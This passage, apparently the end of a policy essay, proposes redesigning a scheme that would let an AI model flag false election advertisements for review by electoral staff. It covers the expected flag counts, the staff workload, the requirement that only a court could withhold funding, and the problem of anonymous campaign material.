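| Appeals | Losing candidates run out of money or patience | Few appeals, but many errors in a blind recheck | Automatic review by a person before any loss |

The useful part of the proposal is the model's ability to read every advertisement. In a redesigned scheme, it would examine about 20 factual statements from each candidate's advertisements, or 4,000 in total. If 40 of them are false and the model's accuracy is unchanged, it would flag 115 statements, of which 36 are false. That is close to the 117 allegations that South Australia's commission assessed in 2022. At three hours per flag, a little more than two people could review them in four weeks. The 79 wrong flags would take up some of the body's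 staff time, but no candidate would lose money over them.

Staff would ask the candidate for evidence, publish a finding with reasons, and request a correction as prominent as the advertisement. "Repeatedly false" would then mean that the candidate repeated the same claim after receiving the finding. That repetition is far better evidence than a count of verdicts that the candidate knew the claim was false, though a candidate may sincerely believe the finding is wrong. A candidate who challenges the finding in court should therefore keep the money until the court rules.

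Only a court could withhold funding, and the amount should depend on what the candidate spent on the false advertisement. Because the state pays after the election, the court has time to hear the case. The threat of losing funding could still hurt candidates without savings, who borrow against the repayment. The state could guarantee those loans and recover the money later if the court rules against the candidate.

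The redesign doesn't catch lies in debates and speeches, or anything published the night before the vote. It also doesn't catch anonymous material, such as the letter a Labor official described to Ng, which told a whole suburb that the government would knock down its houses and build apartments. Withholding candidates' money can't deter an author nobody can identify, so the electoral body would have to send that suburb a correction.
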